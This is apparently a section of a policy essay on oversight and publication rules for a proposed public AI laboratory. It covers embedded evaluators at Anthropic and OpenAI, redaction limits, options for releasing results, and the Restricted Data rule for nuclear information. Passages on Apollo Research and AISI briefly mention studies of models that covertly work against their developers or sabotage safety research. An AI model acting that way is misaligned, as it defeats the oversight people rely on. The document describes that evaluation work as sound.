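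Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that a published benchmark could help adversaries work out which attacks the government can detect. That is a good reason to keep part of the process secret, but it doesn't justify hiding the whole framework. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that the thresholds in export rules have long been public, such as the strength of encryption that needs a licence, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. The White House's public defence is weaker. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, a spokesperson said that the government need not broadcast something just because it is unclassified.

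Hickok also objects that the June executive order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives GAO no role. GAO can review an agency without authorization from the order. But the NSA decides which models the framework covers, so the exception for foreign intelligence records could make such a review difficult. A public laboratory could avoid much of this trouble if the law funding it named its auditor and required a yearly public report.

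### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside assessors used to have little control over what the public learned. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI made the final decision in 2025 on which of their findings went into its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. METR (2025) reviewed the methods of OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss and had to cut a reference to an unpublished draft because OpenAI considered the draft confidential. METR disclosed the edit and said its conclusions had not changed.

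The terms at Anthropic are now much better. In October 2026 the company gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment staff. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions only within narrow categories it set in advance, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the contents.

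Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it shows the evidence to outsiders who can report their conclusions.

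Anthropic's August risk report shows why this access matters. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, an outside reader, could correct the impression left by the public wording only because it had read the private version. It calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

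OpenAI announced its own arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on November 16. It has four assessors, each with a different task:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good results.
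- Transluce has six weeks to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect faults such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Thezvi objects that none of the four evaluators is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

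Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that the assessors do not have the employee-like access that Altman promised in September. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can interview and can withhold information for reasons such as security or intellectual property. This criticism seems right, because asking an employee who knows about a problem is often the quickest way to find it. Still, the arrangement is a clear improvement on 2025, and the assessors are allowed to describe the limits on their work, so readers can discount the results accordingly.

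### Could a public laboratory accept inspectors like these?

A public laboratory could accept similar inspectors, and it has fewer commercial reasons than a company to resist them. Two full-time inspectors would cost $400,000 a year at the illustrative salary of $200,000. They should be able to choose whom they interview, read all incident records, and publish without the director's approval. According to CNA, METR has proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and that the public learn about any limits on access. These proposals would also suit a laboratory.

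Confidentiality would be the main obstacle to oversight. A company that lent the laboratory an unreleased model would have to let inspectors see the work, and might object if those inspectors also worked for a rival. Anthropic handles this by separating the METR team that works with it from METR's other staff, who cannot see the team's work. Inspectors of classified projects would need clearances, so the laboratory might need one team for its open machines and another for its classified ones.

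The laboratory should not choose its own inspectors. Companies choose their own assessors, which is one of the main reasons to doubt those assessors' independence. GAO in the United States, or the National Audit Office in the UK, could appoint the laboratory's inspectors for a fixed term. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a waiting period for people who move between auditing and the AI industry, which would also be sensible for people moving to or from the laboratory. It also recommends that audit findings lapse once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. For example, an inspection of a sealed test network should lapse when staff connect the network to something new.

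The US government already asks companies to accept this kind of scrutiny. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that six companies signed a White House accord in September that calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on December 3 the companies agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the year. The accord is voluntary and does not cover the government's own testers. A national laboratory that trains dangerous models should meet at least the standard the president set for companies.

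### Five ways to handle results

The laboratory also has to decide who may see what its researchers find. The choices range from open publication to classification, and each has a precedent:

| Choice | Who sees the results | Example | Most suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication | Everyone | AISI's study of whether models sabotage safety research | Small model organisms and defences |
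| Delayed publication | Everyone, after a fix or warning | AISI's incident report, a week after the discovery | Software flaws and new ways past safeguards |
| Public summary with a restricted annex | Everyone sees the conclusions, approved readers the details | Anthropic's February 2026 risk report | Tests of dangerous capabilities |
| Disclosure only to developers | The company that can fix the problem | NNSA's list of nuclear warning signs for Anthropic | Details that would help attackers for years |
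| Classification | People with clearances who need to know | NNSA's nuclear tests of Claude | Weapons secrets |

Open publication helps people the researchers have never met. For example, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for the US Congress by Harris and Cho, cites AISI's public *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025.

Delaying publication is useful when someone can fix the problem in the meantime. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish. The delay needs a firm limit, or a slow developer could postpone publication indefinitely. Many security researchers give software makers 90 days, which would be a reasonable starting point. A delay achieves less for an open-weight model, because its developer cannot recall copies already released.

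A restricted annex lets a few outsiders check whether the public summary is fair. METR did this for Anthropic's February report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Brundage and colleagues propose giving full audit reports to company boards and some regulators, and a redacted version to the public. A laboratory could give its annexes to its inspectors, the risk panel and the relevant committees.

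If the laboratory reports a flaw only to the model's developer, that company can choose to ignore it, and rivals whose models may well have the same flaw might not find out. The laboratory should at least tell every developer likely to be affected, and its inspectors should check whether they acted.

### Nuclear information is secret from the start

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons as "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because no official has to decide to classify it. Other US government information generally becomes classified only when an authorised official decides that its release would damage national security. Unlike most classified information, Restricted Data does not become public automatically after a set number of years.

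The law makes no exception for information that someone works out independently. In 1979 the government won a temporary court order stopping a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, even though the writer had never had access to classified documents. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the courts never settled whether applying the law to independently derived information is constitutional.

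An AI model might combine facts from public sources into a correct answer about weapon design, and that answer could be Restricted Data as soon as it appeared on a student's screen. The student probably couldn't tell, and asking a colleague to check it could be an unlawful disclosure. A laboratory should therefore keep nuclear weapons questions off its open machines. It should also tell researchers that if a model produces such an answer unprompted, they should stop, leave the file where it is and call a classification officer.

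Biology and hacking have no equivalent rule. A dangerous answer about a virus stays unclassified unless an official classifies it, so the laboratory would have to control it through its contracts with researchers.

### What secrecy protects, and what it costs

Withholding a detail offers the most protection when the detail is hard to reproduce and directly useful, such as a set of prompts that reliably produces correct laboratory advice on a pathogen. It offers little protection for small model organisms, because they are easy to remake.

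Results that are harmless alone can also become dangerous when combined. In 2026 the Pentagon's weapons testing office put its annual reports behind a login for people with Defense Department access cards. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Military Times, 2026) reports an official's claim that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from them. The worry is reasonable for new reports, and would also apply to a long series of published AI tests. It is less convincing for old reports that anyone could have copied years ago. The office restricted access even though the law required it to publish its reports online, so a legal duty to publish may not be enough unless somebody can enforce it.

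Congress has historically used those reports to decide which weapons to fund, and a critic told Military Times that it now has much less information. The office had also lost about 74 percent of its staff. If a laboratory published nothing, similar cuts could make its tests worse without anyone outside noticing.

Mistakes in secret research also last longer. In the trial of AI help for novice biologists, only a second review of the notebooks showed how often people had chosen materials and methods that could not work. A classified trial might never get a second review. The laboratory could reduce this problem by paying a separate group of approved researchers to replicate its most important restricted results.

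Limits on publication can harm junior researchers' careers. A PhD student needs papers, and a postdoc who spends two years on results that can't be published will struggle to get the next job. Before a project starts, the laboratory should tell the team in writing what it will be able to publish. A team that studies dangerous biology could often publish its method with harmless test questions and keep the real ones in an unpublished annex. Students shouldn't base a whole thesis on work that is likely to stay secret.

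The best default is to publish unless the risk panel gives a written reason for withholding a particular passage. Each restriction should expire after, say, a year unless the panel renews it, though this could not apply to Restricted Data. The panel should also adopt the rule in Apollo's agreement that an unfavourable finding is not in itself a reason for redaction.

### What the laboratory could always publish

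Even a laboratory with many secret projects could publish a yearly account of how it used public money. It could report how many GPU-hours it awarded and how many teams used, the number of projects in each risk tier, and the number the panel refused, with a short reason for each refusal.

The laboratory should also publish a report on every incident, including those that harmed nobody. If the incident occurred in a classified project, the report might give only the date, the general type and whether anyone outside the laboratory was affected.

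The report should also give the number of papers the laboratory delayed or withheld, the average delay, and the number of redactions the inspectors disputed. If the laboratory had only one nuclear project, publishing its exact hours might reveal how large the tests were, so staff could combine those hours with the hours for other classified work. The public could still use the totals to see whether a 5 percent share went to dangerous research and whether secrecy was growing from year to year.
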